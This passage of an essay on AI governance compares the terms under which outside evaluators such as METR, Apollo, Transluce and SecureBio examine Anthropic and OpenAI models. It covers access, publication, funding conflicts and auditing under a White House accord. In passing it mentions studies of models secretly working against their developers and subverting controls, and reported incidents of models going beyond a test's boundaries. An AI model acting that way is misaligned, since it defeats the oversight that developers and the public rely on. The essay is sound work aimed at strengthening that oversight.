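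OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, whose terms the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of trained models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

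Four of the arrangements compare as follows:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Topic | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | No veto; Anthropic can remove material in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
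| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | Four agreed claims about models subverting controls | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and test results for six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

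METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the four on all three questions. OpenAI's are more restrictive, and thezvi argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat system, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed, but METR can set its own priorities within that training run.

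Under its terms on interviews, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers would know that something was missing, even though they wouldn't know what it was.

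Mother Jones points out that OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo can interview. Suppose 10 of a company's 200 researchers know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 20 researchers at random has about a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero, even if it picks them only because they know most about the agreed topic.

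These projects mostly examine whether models misbehave without being attacked, so they will provide less evidence about how well a model or its filters withstand a determined outsider. METR has already helped stress-test OpenAI's monitoring, which is closer to adversarial testing, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader exercise but not yet on its scope. By late November, the main change since October was that contracts were in place and evaluators had started work. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report, but most findings were still to come.

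### Who pays, and who chooses

Evaluators have long depended on companies' goodwill. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that companies had given it some non-public access and free computing time, without any formal arrangement. A company that disliked an evaluation could deny the evaluator access to its next model.

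The new arrangements involve more money. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Faculty's planned work includes adversarial testing, so these ties bear directly on any robustness claim it endorses. Accenture wouldn't meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argued that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

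Goodfire's case is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer suggests some independence, but a firm still has reasons to stay on good terms with a client that may want to buy it.

None of this shows that money has changed a finding. A fair test would compare two teams with the same fixed model, access and budget, one chosen and paid by the company and the other by an independent fund. If the company's teams reported fewer serious failures across many such pairs, funding or selection would be a likely cause. Comparing published reports would be much less informative, because companies may give easier questions to evaluators who are friendlier to them.

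The White House accord of 29 September lets the companies choose their own auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it voluntarily. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. The signatories will develop standards together, and the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's board.

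This could still improve security, since a board that learns of a broken safeguard can order a repair. But it gives the public no right to see the report, and it lets companies choose a lenient auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article on what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but her question is fair. An official task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Until some government sets rules, a company can end most of these arrangements by not renewing them.

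According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But a regulator sends those examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself and can presumably ask it to leave.

### What companies have reason to protect

Companies have three good reasons to limit access or publication. The first is their users' privacy. People type medical and financial details into chatbots without agreeing to let outside researchers read them. Evaluators can usually work without this data, so privacy seldom causes a serious conflict. Some questions are harder to answer without it, such as how often real attackers succeed.

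The second is the risk of helping attackers. Anthropic says some information about its safety work could be useful to malicious people, and Nasr and colleagues withheld the code for their attack on Magika for the same reason. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Some of these tests use models with weakened safeguards, so a company can reasonably insist on strict containment.

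Trade secrets are the hardest of the three. The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One measure under discussion in October was to have employees watch evaluators at work, which could frighten staff who want to report a problem. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems reasonable for individuals. Evaluators can provide much of the protection themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the strictest limiting information to particular people within the organisation.

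Casper and colleagues point out that other industries solved similar problems long ago. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for breaking them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants. An AI company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them. Evaluators can also test a model without holding a copy by running their programs on the company's computers.

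A pilot by Google and the auditing organisation AVERI took this further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that AVERI wanted to test Google's Gemini without revealing its questions, while Google wanted to keep the model's weights secret. After both approved the code, the questions and weights were sent, encrypted, to a protected part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. This stops a company from preparing a model for known questions, a risk that Casper and colleagues raised in objecting to queries. But AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially, and no safety score for Gemini became public. The technology can protect both sides' secrets during a test, but a contract still has to determine what happens to the results.

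### Terms that both sides could accept

The difficult cases are those in which a trade secret is also evidence of a risk. If a filter fails because of how the company trained it, an evaluator may not be able to explain the failure without describing the training. A contract can't remove this conflict, but it can stop the company from settling it alone. Several terms would help, some of which METR, Anthropic or the evaluators' open letter have already put forward:

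- **Topic.** Both sides agree on a starting question. The evaluator may follow the evidence beyond it and publicly list any request that the company refused.
- **Staff.** The evaluator chooses whom to interview, in private, and the company promises not to punish anyone for answering within the agreed rules.
- **Publication.** The company has a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request removals in categories that the contract defines. It can't rewrite conclusions or change their emphasis. The report marks every removal.
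- **Disputes.** A third person whom both sides trust reads the disputed passage under a confidentiality agreement and decides.
- **Working attacks.** The evaluator reports an attack at once and publishes its success rate on schedule, but holds back the details that would let others repeat it until the company fixes the flaw or 90 days pass.
- **Payment.** The fee doesn't depend on the findings, and the evaluator has no other significant business with the company. A fund shared by several companies would be better still.
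- **Repetition.** The company keeps the exact system that the evaluator tested, including its filters, so that a second team can repeat the test or try a stronger attack.

The last term would do the most for reproducibility, and it would be a much smaller concession for a company than opening its training records. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a leading company will accept many of the listed terms on publication. The terms on staff would be harder to enforce, because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

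Every published evaluation should also state what access the evaluator had and what the company withheld, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Finding no successful attack in six weeks with selected models is weaker evidence of security than finding none in a year with access to the weights, the filters and the people who built them.
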